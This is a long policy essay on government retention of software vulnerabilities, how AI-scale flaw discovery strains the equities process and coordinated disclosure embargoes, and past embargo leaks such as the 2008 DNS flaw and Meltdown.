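Rob Joyce, who ran the American process in 2017, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted by the National Cryptologic Foundation). A former NSA employee told the Washington Post that the intelligence from EternalBlue had been "unreal". Some of it may have prevented harm comparable to WannaCry's, but nobody outside the agencies can check whether it did.

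Police also argue for keeping flaws because strong encryption prevents them from reading intercepted messages. Hacking a suspect's phone lets them read those messages without asking companies to weaken encryption for everybody. A flaw they use against a few dozen suspects under warrant exposes other people less than a deliberate weakness in every phone would.

Disclosure can cause harm too. Attackers study fixes, so people who are slow to update may be worse off than if the flaw had not been disclosed. If the agency has already used the flaw, past targets can also learn from the vendor's announcement what to look for in their records. IBTimes UK reported that Dave Aitel, who had worked for the NSA, and Matt Tait, who had worked for GCHQ, called the process "broken". Part of their complaint was that officials gave up valuable tools for small and uncertain gains in public safety.

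Some evidence at the time supported that complaint. If secret flaws lasted almost seven years on average, as Ablon and Bogart estimated, disclosing one would seldom have stopped an adversary who was about to find it. The complaint is much weaker for a flaw that others are likely to find within months.

### What AI does to the balance

Let *b* be the monthly value of the intelligence from a kept flaw, and *r* the monthly rate of rediscovery. When somebody else finds the flaw, let *q* be the chance that they are an attacker, and *H* the extra harm they do because the government kept quiet. If the government keeps the flaw until someone else finds it, the average net benefit is

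*b* / *r* − *q* × *H*

At the RAND monthly rate of 0.012, a flaw lasts 83 months on average. At 0.14, the rate for Android flaws in their first month, it would last seven months. The faster rate cuts the total value of the intelligence by a factor of about twelve, while the expected harm stays the same. A flaw worth keeping at the slower rate could therefore easily be worth fixing at the faster one.

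Annual reconsideration also makes less sense. The chance that someone else finds a flaw before its first yearly review rises from 13% at the slower rate to 81% at the faster one. At the faster rate, there is a 24% chance that someone else finds the flaw during the two months a disputed case can spend in the process. These figures assume a constant rate of discovery. A flaw that survives its first month may well last longer, but a board can't tell in advance which flaws will.

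Rediscovery no longer requires much skill either. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026), a reporter who could not code describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on within six hours. More than 40,000 websites used the add-on. It is an easy target compared with a modern phone, but an agency that keeps a flaw of this kind is relying on nobody else looking. Agencies also lose stockpiled flaws when vendors fix them without knowing that anyone was keeping them. Microsoft's record July update fixed hundreds of flaws, and *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) counts another 427 in Chromium, the code on which Microsoft's Edge browser is built.

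An abundance of flaws can also lower both *b* and *H*. If an agency can find a replacement in a week, it loses little by giving up a flaw, so *b* is small. But if Windows contains a hundred similar flaws, an adversary who loses one will use another, so *H* is small too. Which effect is larger probably depends on the product. The NSA may have a dozen other ways into a server that runs libharrow, and thousands of companies would benefit from the fix, but it may have no other way into the latest iPhone.

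The supply of exploitable flaws may eventually run out. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, argues that vendors could use AI to find and fix flaws faster than exploit sellers can use them. Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that agencies would then be competing with the vendors' AI systems. Each remaining flaw would become more valuable, and the pressure to keep it would grow at the same time as fixing it would bring the software closer to being secure. So even if agencies lose little by disclosing a flaw while flaws are abundant, they may argue harder over individual flaws later.

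### Whether to move beyond the process

In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that a coming AI-driven surge in vulnerabilities requires changes to how the United States retains flaws for offensive operations. They call for moving beyond the present process, although Daniel once ran it and both have defended it against exaggerated accounts of the stockpile.

The number of flaws alone makes their case plausible. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, while Project Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious ones in a month. If American agencies found a hundredth as many with their own models, the board would have a hundred cases to review at each monthly meeting, which would take nearly 17 hours at ten minutes per case.

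Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, suggests that widespread vulnerabilities may again drive incidents, as they did in January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm led his investment bank to disconnect from the internet for a week. This is another reason to expect the harm from unfixed flaws to grow. If Healey is right, a government that keeps a flaw in common software takes a greater risk than it would if most attackers quietly tricked individual employees.

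A board designed for such numbers would have to settle most cases by rule. For example, agencies could send every flaw in widely used software to its maintainers unless an agency asked within a few days to keep it. The board would then examine only those requests. Permission to keep a flaw could lapse after 90 days unless the board renewed it. At the faster rediscovery rate, this would cut the chance that someone else finds the flaw before a review from 81% to 34%. Congress could also write the default into law. The 2017 charter is only executive policy, so a president can replace it without asking Congress. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposed a similar statute before the current surge, partly because agencies were already getting better at finding flaws.

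The case against automatic disclosure rests on competition with China. Uren (2025) summarises an Atlantic Council study that compared how the United States and China obtain zero-days and concluded that the United States needs a stronger supply of exploits to remain competitive. On this view, disclosing flaws automatically would weaken the United States while China kept collecting them. The argument is strongest for hardened targets, where exploits are scarce and expensive. It isn't a reason for an agency to keep a libharrow flaw that a Chinese team with a good model could find next month.

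A more awkward problem is that maintainers are already far behind on Anthropic's reports. If the NSA also sent libharrow's two volunteers 50 flaws a month, most would go unfixed while the reports sat in an inbox that an intruder might be reading. Agencies would need to spread out their reports and either include tested patches or pay someone to write them. This would delay disclosure without giving anyone permission to use the flaws in the meantime.

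Disclosing flaws quickly by default, with short, renewable exceptions, seems better supported than either the present process or a ban on keeping flaws. Governments would lose little by disclosing flaws in common software, where replacements are plentiful and rediscovery is fast, and the board would have time to debate the hard cases. The weak point is the classified exemption for partner agreements and sensitive operations. If that exemption stayed unchanged, agencies could use it to keep the flaws they most wanted.

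### AI companies have no equivalent board

The charter binds government agencies. An American AI company that finds a flaw in someone else's software has no general legal duty to tell the maintainers, submit the flaw for review or count the flaws it withholds. It may publish a disclosure policy, but it interprets that policy itself and can change it. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and security did not close this gap. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, pointed out that the order provides for testing what models can do but sets up no process for disclosing the flaws they find.

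A lab has reason to use an equities process even though it normally has no wish to hack anyone, because it ends up keeping flaws whenever it finds them faster than it can report them. Of the 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed by November, Anthropic had reported at most 1,862. Roughly 4,000 remained unreported, some of them duplicates, and Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of reviewers. Unlike the dozens of flaws the NSA keeps, most of these are not finished exploits. But users of the affected software are just as exposed as if the company had kept the flaws on purpose, and the list would be very useful to a thief.

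A lab could start by logging every finding on the day someone validates it. By default, it would report each one to the maintainers within a fixed number of days, and anyone who wanted to wait longer would have to give a written reason and an end date for the delay. The charter's defensive questions would apply almost unchanged, and the lab could use them to decide which findings to handle first. It would drop the intelligence questions, since a private company has no lawful espionage to weigh against the public's safety. Instead, it would need to ask whether the maintainers can handle the report, whether to involve a coordinator, and how soon other models will be able to find the same flaw.

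The harder task is choosing who sits on the board, because a lab has several reasons to handle a flaw badly:

- Dramatic discoveries advertise the model, so the marketing department will want to announce them early and in detail.
- Customers may pay for early warnings, which gives the lab a reason to serve them before an unpaid maintainer.
- An unfixed flaw in a competitor's product is embarrassing for the competitor, while one in the lab's own product is embarrassing for the lab.
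- Unpublished flaws make good test material for the next model, and they lose that value once the fix is public.
- Governments buy the lab's services and can also restrict its products.

A government can put real pressure on an AI company to delay reporting a flaw. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse if an agency asked it to hold a report for a month. Nothing suggests that any agency has asked for this, but labs should decide how they would respond before one does.

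People who answer to the sales or government-contracts teams should therefore have no vote on the board. At least one member should come from outside the lab, ideally someone who has maintained open-source software, and that member should have the power to order a report sent. An auditor could check the log and publish how many findings the lab holds, how many it has reported and how long the rest have waited, without revealing anything about a particular flaw. The main drawback is delay. If the board considered every finding, they would all have to wait in another queue, so it should see only the exceptions.

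### When a government hears before there is a fix

Governments increasingly receive reports about flaws that others have found. These reports can help defenders, but some of the recipients work closely with agencies that exploit flaws. The three main reporting schemes differ a good deal in whom they cover.

| | Gold Eagle (United States) | Vulnerability rules of 2021 (China) | Cyber Resilience Act (European Union) |
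|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | AI companies, infrastructure operators and others, voluntarily | Companies that provide software or network equipment in China | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU |
| What | Flaws found with AI | Any flaw in their own products | Flaws in their products that attackers are already using |
| When | No deadline | Within 48 hours of learning of the flaw | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within 14 days of a fix |
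| To whom | A reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University, which works with federal agencies | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Limits on the recipient's use | None in the executive order; a 2015 law may restrict use | No published ban on intelligence use | Confidentiality rules, but no explicit ban on intelligence use |

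#### Gold Eagle and its critics

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Its staff would check reports, remove duplicates, decide what needs fixing first and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle, with the departments of War and Homeland Security as partners. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix a flaw. Officials told The Record that it was already receiving reports of flaws and that they were still building a system to pass them on without leaks. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not yet explained how it would protect sensitive data.

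Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, thinks the Gold Eagle clearinghouse could help maintainers by checking and merging reports before they arrive. But in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she warns that the clearinghouse can only coordinate its own participants, while everyone else keeps scanning the same code. She also points out that a central store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for hackers. The government's recent security record is not encouraging, since the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps run Gold Eagle, had left access keys in a public code repository for six months.

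Others question whether the programme has the right people. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon team that receives the reports lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. She said researchers have built decades of trust with that team and have working relationships with CISA, but no such ties to the Treasury. Alex Stamos, a security executive, thought the private sector was already doing the job well and wanted the government to rebuild CISA. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs a rival coordination project, was more hopeful. He expected finders to use Gold Eagle for flaws that need a national response, and saw particular value in the government telling operators what to do about them. The criticisms about staffing and theft seem stronger than the one about duplication, because no private project can warn every power company in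 the country with a government's authority.

It is unclear what would stop an agency from using a reported flaw. The order requires the Treasury to consult the director of the NSA when forming the clearinghouse, but it sets no limits on what agencies may do with the reports. Another part of the order does call for conditions on use when companies give the government early access to their models.

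The equities process does little to stop agencies from using a reported flaw before it is fixed. Flaws from outside researchers skip the board if the government means to disclose them quickly, and a flaw counts as publicly known once its maintainers have heard of it. In either case, an agency could use the flaw against a foreign target in the weeks before the fix without a decision from the board. Britain has a similar arrangement. According to SecurityWeek, flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC stay outside GCHQ's process, so they can't be formally retained, but no independent body is in charge of what happens before the fix.

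The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to a legal barrier. It lets federal agencies use information shared under it only for listed purposes, mainly protecting computer systems and dealing with certain serious crimes and threats, and foreign espionage is not on the list. However, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, advised companies to check whether their dealings with Gold Eagle would qualify under the act, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A lab would be safer with a written agreement that bars offensive use, requires a record of who opens each report and keeps reports away from the NSA's hacking teams. The lab can also tell the maintainers first, so that work on a fix does not depend on the clearinghouse.

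#### China's 48-hour rule

Under Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021, a company must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within 48 hours, whether or not a fix exists. The rules encourage outside researchers to report flaws but don't require them to. Researchers may not publish details before a fix unless the authorities agree, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry shares the reports it receives with the police ministry and the national response team.

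The Log4j case showed that the Chinese government expects companies to tell it about flaws promptly. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source logging software, and told the maintainers in the usual way. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the division for six months because it had not informed officials promptly. The 48-hour reporting duty may not have applied, since Alibaba did not make Log4j.

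Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council in 2023 that flaw reports sent to the ministry reach organisations with links to Chinese intelligence. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the rules probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state hackers. Neither finding proves that officials took a particular flaw from a company's report and used it in an attack, and Chinese hackers can find flaws themselves. But the rules guarantee that the government learns of flaws early, and they contain no public safeguard against using that knowledge. If a company with obligations in China is told about a flaw under embargo, the Chinese government may therefore learn of it two days later.

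#### Europe's narrower duty

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. They apply only once attackers are using a flaw (*Policy Pulse*, 2026), so a lab that finds a new flaw in somebody else's code doesn't have to report it. If criminals began exploiting libharrow, a company that sells an operating system containing it would have to send a first warning within 24 hours of finding out. The two volunteers would generally be exempt because they don't supply libharrow commercially.

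Manufacturers have to report a flaw only once at least one attacker has it, which limits what governments can gain from the reports. Some danger remains, because a flaw that one criminal group is using may be new to everyone else, and the early warnings can arrive well before a fix. In 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft and asked legislators to forbid agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attacks. Legislators did not add the ban, so any limit on a member state's use of a reported flaw has to come from its own national law. The final law does let a national response team delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries, such as during an embargo, and in exceptional cases lets a manufacturer ask for details to stay with the first team.

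## How an embargo across many vendors is run

Most published advice on disclosure assumes one finder and one vendor. The libharrow flaw involves two volunteer maintainers, 23 distributors, several hosting companies and an unknown number of other operators, and nearly all of them have to wait for someone upstream before they can do much. Two guides deal with cases like this. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, published *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The other guide is from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that often acts as coordinator. Both are only advice and leave the specific numbers to the participants. FIRST, for instance, asks finders to allow vendors a "reasonable embargo period" but doesn't say how long that is.

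### Finding everyone who has the flaw

Maintainers of an open-source library seldom know who uses it, because anyone can copy the code into a product without telling them. FIRST therefore wants vendors to keep an inventory of the outside components in their products, so that a company can tell it is affected when a report about libharrow arrives, but many companies have no such inventory. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the Log4j flaw and was still fairly sure it had missed some (CERT/CC, *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*). Red Hat, a large Linux distributor, also missed some affected projects, and admitted that a 2018 flaw in several container tools became public before those projects had heard about it (Danen, 2018, *Red Hat's disclosure process*).

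The search also has to cover software that has the same mistake in separately written code. FIRST uses "peer vendors" for companies at the same level of the supply chain, including those that have written their own version of the same technology. When one of them publishes a fix, attackers can check whether the others have the same flaw. FIRST's example is httpoxy, a flaw in how web servers pass requests to other programs. People found it in 2001 and rediscovered it many times, but nobody looked widely for it in other products until 2016, after an exploit had been seen in the wild. That search led to 14 CVE identifiers. The finder of the libharrow flaw could use the same AI model to check other archive libraries before reporting anything. Each match would allow more users to be protected, but would also add another party to the embargo.

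With this many parties, the finder will probably want a coordinator. CERT/CC suggests one when the finder is inexperienced or short of capacity, several vendors are involved, the participants disagree, or the flaw threatens important infrastructure. An AI company with thousands of other findings to report will almost certainly be short of capacity. The coordinator keeps a directory of security contacts, passes the report on, relays questions and mediates disputes. If several coordinators get involved, FIRST wants them to choose a lead, because confusion between them can cause details to get out early.

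### Who hears when, and how much

Thousands of organisations have a legitimate interest in the libharrow flaw. A bank that runs the library on its servers, for example, is at risk and would want to know. But until someone has written a fix or found a workaround, the bank can do little with the information, and telling it adds to the risk of a leak. CERT/CC orders notifications by asking what each party needs to do in response. Under that test, an organisation at risk needs to know early only if it also needs to act early.

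Maintainers hear first because everyone else is waiting for their fix. Distributors hear next, once there is a patch to adapt and test. Large operators usually follow, but CERT/CC notes that infrastructure and service providers sometimes hear earlier if they can protect themselves before a fix exists. Early notice matters most when the flaw affects the machines that deliver the fix. For example, if a distributor's update servers unpack uploaded archives with libharrow, an attacker could take over the servers and send malicious updates to the distributor's users.

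Security vendors, which sell tools that detect or block attacks, can do useful work with little notice. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) describes how his employer, Semgrep, learned of a serious flaw about a day before its planned announcement. Semgrep's staff added detections to their product and drafted notices to customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the affected software's vendor had released its patch, so even a day is long enough for an embargo to fail.

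Here is one possible schedule for libharrow. The days are illustrative.

| Party | Work it can do before release | Detail it needs | When it hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Write the fix | Full report and the malformed archive | At once |
| Distributors | Adapt, build and test updates | The patch and a way to check that it works | Seven days before release |
| Hosting companies | Switch off or filter the dangerous feature | A mitigation (a step that reduces the danger without fixing the flaw) | Five days before release |
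| Security vendors | Write detection rules | Enough to recognise an attack | One day before release |
| Other operators | Arrange staff and a maintenance window | The date, the product and the worst-case damage | Two days before release, by public notice |

The public notice in the last row is what FIRST calls disclosure of limited information. It can include the product's name, the worst-case impact and where the full advisory will appear, but not the type of flaw or anything about the code. FIRST recommends considering it when so many vendors are affected that secrecy would be difficult. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced on 28 April 2016 that they would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May, giving users five days to prepare. Oracle publishes a similar notice five days before each of its quarterly updates.

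AI agents have made such notices riskier than they were in 2016, but how much riskier depends on the product. Attackers search OpenSSL constantly, so they learn little from a notice that names it. Libharrow is small and obscure, so naming it would shrink the search from all open-source software to a few thousand lines of code. Its maintainers might do better with a shorter notice or none.

A proof of concept, meaning an input or program that demonstrates the flaw, is the most detailed thing a finder can share. FIRST suggests giving it only to a limited audience, including the affected vendors, so that attackers have to spend time building their own. But AI can work out a flaw from its patch, so a distributor who has the patch already has most of the sensitive information. It still makes sense to withhold the proof of concept, in this case a malformed archive, from hosting companies and security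 vendors, provided they can test their filters some other way.

### Setting the date and agreeing what ends the embargo early

FIRST wants participants to settle the timetable early and allow for the time downstream vendors need. In practice, this means deciding which slow parties to wait for. If 22 of the distributors could ship a libharrow update in three days and one needed three weeks, waiting for the slowest would leave everyone else's users exposed for another 18 days to the risk that someone else finds the flaw.

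A proposal alone doesn't bind anyone to an embargo. According to CERT/CC, participants should keep quiet until they have explicitly rejected every proposed embargo, nobody has accepted a proposal in a reasonable time, the agreed date has passed, or the embargo has ended early. So if libharrow's volunteers never reply, the finder is free to publish after a reasonable time. New parties can also join an embargo already under way.

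Once the flaw is public, secrecy no longer helps the people who need protection. CERT/CC wants everyone to be ready to drop the embargo immediately and publish whatever advice they have, even if only an acknowledgement that someone is working on the problem. The decision is harder when the signs are ambiguous, such as a rumour, a leaked CVE number or a suspicious entry in one company's logs. In October 2026 Chainguard, which distributes ready-built software packages, shipped a fix for PHP more than six hours before the agreed release because its chief executive believed attacks had begun. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), the PHP Foundation called this a unilateral breach and said its team had found no working public exploit.

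Participants could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in advance what evidence would end the embargo and who would judge it. For libharrow, anyone who saw signs of an attack could send them to the coordinator, who would have two hours to decide whether to end the embargo. If it ended, everyone could release together. If the attack was real, the two-hour wait would do some harm, but much less than a week of distributors acting on different information.

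CERT/CC's guide recommends against punishing people who are thought to have leaked, while FIRST's suggests that a group could expel a member who breaks its trust. CERT/CC's approach is better for accidents, because the other participants need to hear about a leak within minutes and people who fear expulsion may keep quiet. Expulsion seems reasonable for a company that keeps publishing early to attract attention.

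### Closed lists for distributors

Linux distributors share most of their code, so they run a standing group for embargoed flaws. Openwall, a security project, hosts two private mailing lists for it. One, linux-distros, reaches only Linux distributors, while the other also reaches makers of related operating systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days, though the project prefers fewer than seven. A day is a reasonable minimum, although a few hours may help in extreme cases. In 2012 Openwall still allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could fall early in the week.

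To join, a distributor must have users outside its own organisation and a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within ten days of publication. Openwall reasons that a distributor that takes months to ship a fix would gain little from an extra week's notice. Distributors that only rebuild someone else's system must show that early notice would let them release fixes sooner. An existing member or a long-standing participant in the public security list must also vouch for the applicant, and applications are discussed in public. Of libharrow's twenty small distributors, those that copy a larger distributor's packages would probably not qualify.

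The lists also let members use a report only to prepare the fix for their users and, in rare cases, to protect the infrastructure those users depend on most. Members may not warn customers or colleagues elsewhere in the company. Nor may they ship the fix early, even without saying what it is for, because an attacker could notice the change. A member who leaks information has to tell the reporter and the list urgently, then investigate how far it spread.

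Openwall expresses some of these limits with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for how widely a recipient may share information. Red restricts it to the people who received it. Amber normally lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green extends it to a wider community, and white (now called clear) removes the restriction. Reports on the lists are amber, but Openwall doesn't let recipients tell clients or the rest of their organisation. Spelling out such changes is worthwhile because a company's staff who followed the ordinary amber rules in good faith could warn thousands of customers.

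Some participants prefer a written confidentiality agreement. Gentoo, a Linux distribution run by volunteers, has one for the people who maintain its packages. Morten Linderud, who has handled several embargoes for Arch Linux, another community distribution, cites it as a good example. His experience shows that embargoes don't require a company with a legal department. A contract gives the finder someone to sue after a leak, but it doesn't help the users who were attacked. It can also be slow to negotiate. FIRST recommends arranging confidential channels before they are needed.

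When an embargo on the lists ends, the original reporter must publicly post enough detail for non-members to fix the flaw too, so that members' advantage is only temporary. The reporter may hold back a separate exploit, but Openwall encourages publishing it within 30 days.

### Why the kernel developers keep their distance

The Linux kernel's security team is reluctant to let distributors' schedules delay a fix. Its seven-day limit starts when a fix is ready, but the 14-day limit on linux-distros starts with the first message to the list, whether or not a fix exists. If a reporter told both groups on the same day and the fix took three weeks, the list's rules would require publication a week before the fix was ready. The kernel documentation therefore tells reporters not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix, and Openwall's rules give the same instruction. The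 security team also can't sign confidentiality agreements, because it isn't a formal body.

Neither limit caps the total time a flaw stays secret. *(linux-)distros list use statistics* (Solar Designer, 2017) discusses list statistics that include embargoes of 96 and 28 days for two kernel flaws, counting the time before they were reported to the list. A finder who wants to cap the total has to count from the first private report.

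In November 2026 the Linux kernel developers expanded their rule that reporters must treat AI-found bugs as public. The fix and a description, without exploit details, now go through the normal public process, while the full report goes privately to the maintainers, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, mentions the practical advantage that several kernel teams run automated tests on publicly posted fixes, which privately sent fixes skip.

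Under these rules, large distributors, small distributors and attackers can all start working on AI-found kernel bugs at the same time.

### Deciding whether to tell one more party

Suppose the maintainers and the three large distributors already know about the libharrow flaw, and the finder is considering one more organisation. Let *B* be the harm that its early notice would prevent, *p* the added risk of a leak, and *H* the harm a leak would do. The finder should tell the organisation if

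*B* > *p* × *H*

If a leak would do 100 units of harm and each extra party adds a 1% risk of a leak, telling one more party adds 1 unit of harm on average. A hosting company that could use early notice to protect thousands of customers and prevent 3 units of harm should therefore be told, but a small distributor that could prevent only 0.2 units should not.

The rule favours large organisations, because the benefit of telling an organisation grows with its number of customers while the assumed risk is the same for everyone. Telling all twenty small distributors would prevent 4 units of harm, more than telling the hosting company would. But it would also add about an 18% risk of a leak, or 18 units of expected harm, so the rule leaves them all out.

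Giving every party the same 1% probably understates the risk from large ones. A report to a big company may pass through a couple of dozen people, while a small distributor may have a single volunteer who reads it. If that volunteer added a risk of only 0.1%, the expected harm would be 0.1 units, and the finder should tell the distributor after all. However, CERT/CC warns that a broader audience is more likely to include people who aren't used to handling embargoed information. A finder can estimate the risk better by asking each organisation who will read the report and whether they have handled an embargo before. Openwall similarly subscribes named people to its lists, each with their own encryption key, and refuses addresses that forward to a whole department.

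The finder can also lower the risk of a leak by telling a distributor later. If the risk is proportional to time, a distributor that gets one day's notice instead of 14 adds a risk of about 0.07%. Telling it is worthwhile if that day's notice prevents more than 0.07 units of harm, roughly a third of the original benefit, and a day may well be enough to build and test a small update. A late leak also does less damage, because the fix is ready and everyone can release it at once. Delaying notice will therefore often be better than refusing it. Giving less detail also helps, because it reduces *H*.

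Rediscovery further reduces how much harm a vendor must be able to prevent to justify including it, because a leak does extra harm only if the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret. In the earlier example of a large embargo with fast rediscovery, the secret had a 44% chance of lasting three months, so an extra 1% risk of a leak would add about 0.44 units of expected harm instead of 1. The embargo would still exclude the small distributor, but it would now include one that could prevent half a unit of harm.

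These inputs are all hard to measure. Applicants will exaggerate how many people they protect, and nobody can observe a leak risk of 1%. The rule is still useful for comparing candidates and for spotting bad reasons to include one. For instance, an AI company's biggest customer might expect early notice because of how much it pays, but its *B* is zero if it can do nothing before the patch arrives.

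An embargo can also involve so many parties that, CERT/CC concludes, "you might as well go public". In its example, each party has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking during a case. The flaw would then stay secret 99% of the time with ten parties, 90% with a hundred and 37% with a thousand. With the 1,643 vendors in the Log4j case, it would stay secret about 19% of the time.

### Trust when there are too many flaws

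In October 2026, Red Hat defended the traditional process in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), which argued that the speed of AI "cannot trump the need for a human- (and trust-) driven process". MuyLinux's Spanish article *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) argues at more length that turning a finding into an installed fix takes coordination between people who trust one another, and that faster machines can't create that trust.

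Red Hat has an interest in this process because early notice helps it have updates ready for paying customers on release day. It also sells help with the surge in flaws. In October it opened its Lightwell Clearinghouse to all customers, according to *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). In *The hidden costs of embargoes* (2015), however, Red Hat complained that embargoes left the open-source community with little or no part in security work, and called for a more open process.

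An embargo still depends on trust between vendors. A model can write a patch for libharrow, but the finder also needs 23 distributors, some of them competitors, to hold their updates until the same hour. Each will do so only if it expects the others to. People also have work to do after the fix is out. Red Hat had received 1,132 support cases about Copy Fail, a Linux flaw, by 12 May 2026, eight days after its first security advisory. Many raised detailed questions that a standard list of answers couldn't cover, such as those from customers whose old applications tend to break when they update.

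The defence doesn't reduce the amount of work. If 1% of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported by November needed an embargo across many vendors, that would be about 51 cases over the year. If each lasted 14 days, about two would be running at any time. At 10%, about 20 would be running at once, all from a single finder. Each would need its own list of recipients, date and rules for ending early, and an intruder in one distributor's mailbox could read all 20. Duplicate discoveries add to the risk because, as Moussouris points out, every new finder is another party to the embargo and another possible leak.

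Some maintainers have concluded that secrecy is no longer worth so much effort. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that embargoes matter much less now that attackers can run the same models. He thinks the bottleneck is working out which findings are real, and that outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. He agrees with Red Hat that trust is scarce, but he would use it to check reports, not to keep them secret. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, wants more projects to copy curl and handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, because the projects are "drowning in vulnerability reports".

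A coordinator can refuse most cases, which makes these positions easier to reconcile. Openwall prefers low-severity flaws to go straight to its public list. The libharrow flaw might let an attacker take over a server with one malformed archive, so it could justify a week of attention from 23 distributors. A bug that only crashes the program wouldn't justify that effort, so its finder should send the maintainers a tested patch and let them release it when it's ready.

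## How past embargoes leaked and who was left out

The best-known embargoes failed in different ways: outsiders worked out the flaw from hints or public code changes, some companies were told about the flaw while equally exposed ones weren't, a vendor released its fix before the others, or a recipient passed on the details. In 2026, someone who had never agreed to an embargo published an exploit for an embargoed Linux flaw. Several embargoes failed in more than one way, so the table lists each under its main failure.

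| Case | What went wrong | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | An outsider guessed it and an insider confirmed the guess | Details on 6 August | Details on 21 July |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Outsiders read public code changes | 9 January 2018 | 3 January 2018 |
| Heartbleed | Some companies heard early, then a second finder appeared | 9 April 2014 | 7 April 2014 |
| KRACK | One vendor released its fix early | 16 October 2017 | Fix visible from 30 August, details on 16 October |
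| Windows Remote Desktop, 2012 | A recipient leaked | Exploit code stays private | Code public within three days of the patch |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Suspected leak by a recipient | Patch on 8 July | Attacks from 7 July |
| Dirty Frag (Linux) | An outsider published | 12 May 2026 | 7 May 2026 |

### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to corrupt DNS servers' answers, so that someone who typed their bank's address could end up at an attacker's copy of the site. When a DNS server needs an address it doesn't know, it queries another server and accepts the first reply that carries the right 16-bit number, one of 65,536 possibilities. An attacker can send forged replies that guess the number. This had seemed a modest risk because after a wrong guess the server stored the real answer, often for a day, and didn't send another query until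 it expired. In Kaminsky's attack, the attacker requests names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com, then 2.example.com. Each new name gives the attacker another chance to guess, and one successful forgery can redirect the whole of example.com.

Sixteen people, mostly from organisations that make DNS software, met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to agree on a fix. They decided that servers would send each question from a random port (a numbered channel on the machine), so an attacker would have to guess the port as well. This makes every guessing attack harder, so the patch didn't reveal Kaminsky's trick. Vendors released the patch together on 8 July, after more than three months without a known leak.

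Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he presented the details on 6 August, which would have given operators about a month to install the patch. They got 13 days before Thomas Dullien, a researcher with no inside information, published a largely correct guess on 21 July. A founder of the security firm Matasano had publicly doubted the flaw, and Kaminsky had briefed him to win him over. Matasano posted a full explanation the same day as Dullien's guess and soon withdrew it, but readers had already copied it. Two days later anyone could download a working exploit, and by the end of the month attackers had used the flaw against an AT&T server in Texas.

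Internet providers and other operators of DNS servers had mostly heard nothing before 8 July, so those 13 days were their only head start. Of the visitors who tested their DNS server on Kaminsky's website, 86% had a vulnerable server in the first days and 52% did about two weeks later, though people who run such a test are probably quicker to patch than most. Apple didn't ship its fix until 31 July.

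Matasano did not have a fix to write. Its founder's endorsement may have persuaded some operators to take an unexplained patch seriously, but Kaminsky could have got much of the same benefit from an endorsement by someone at a vendor who already knew about the flaw.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read data it should not be able to access, such as another customer's passwords on a shared server.

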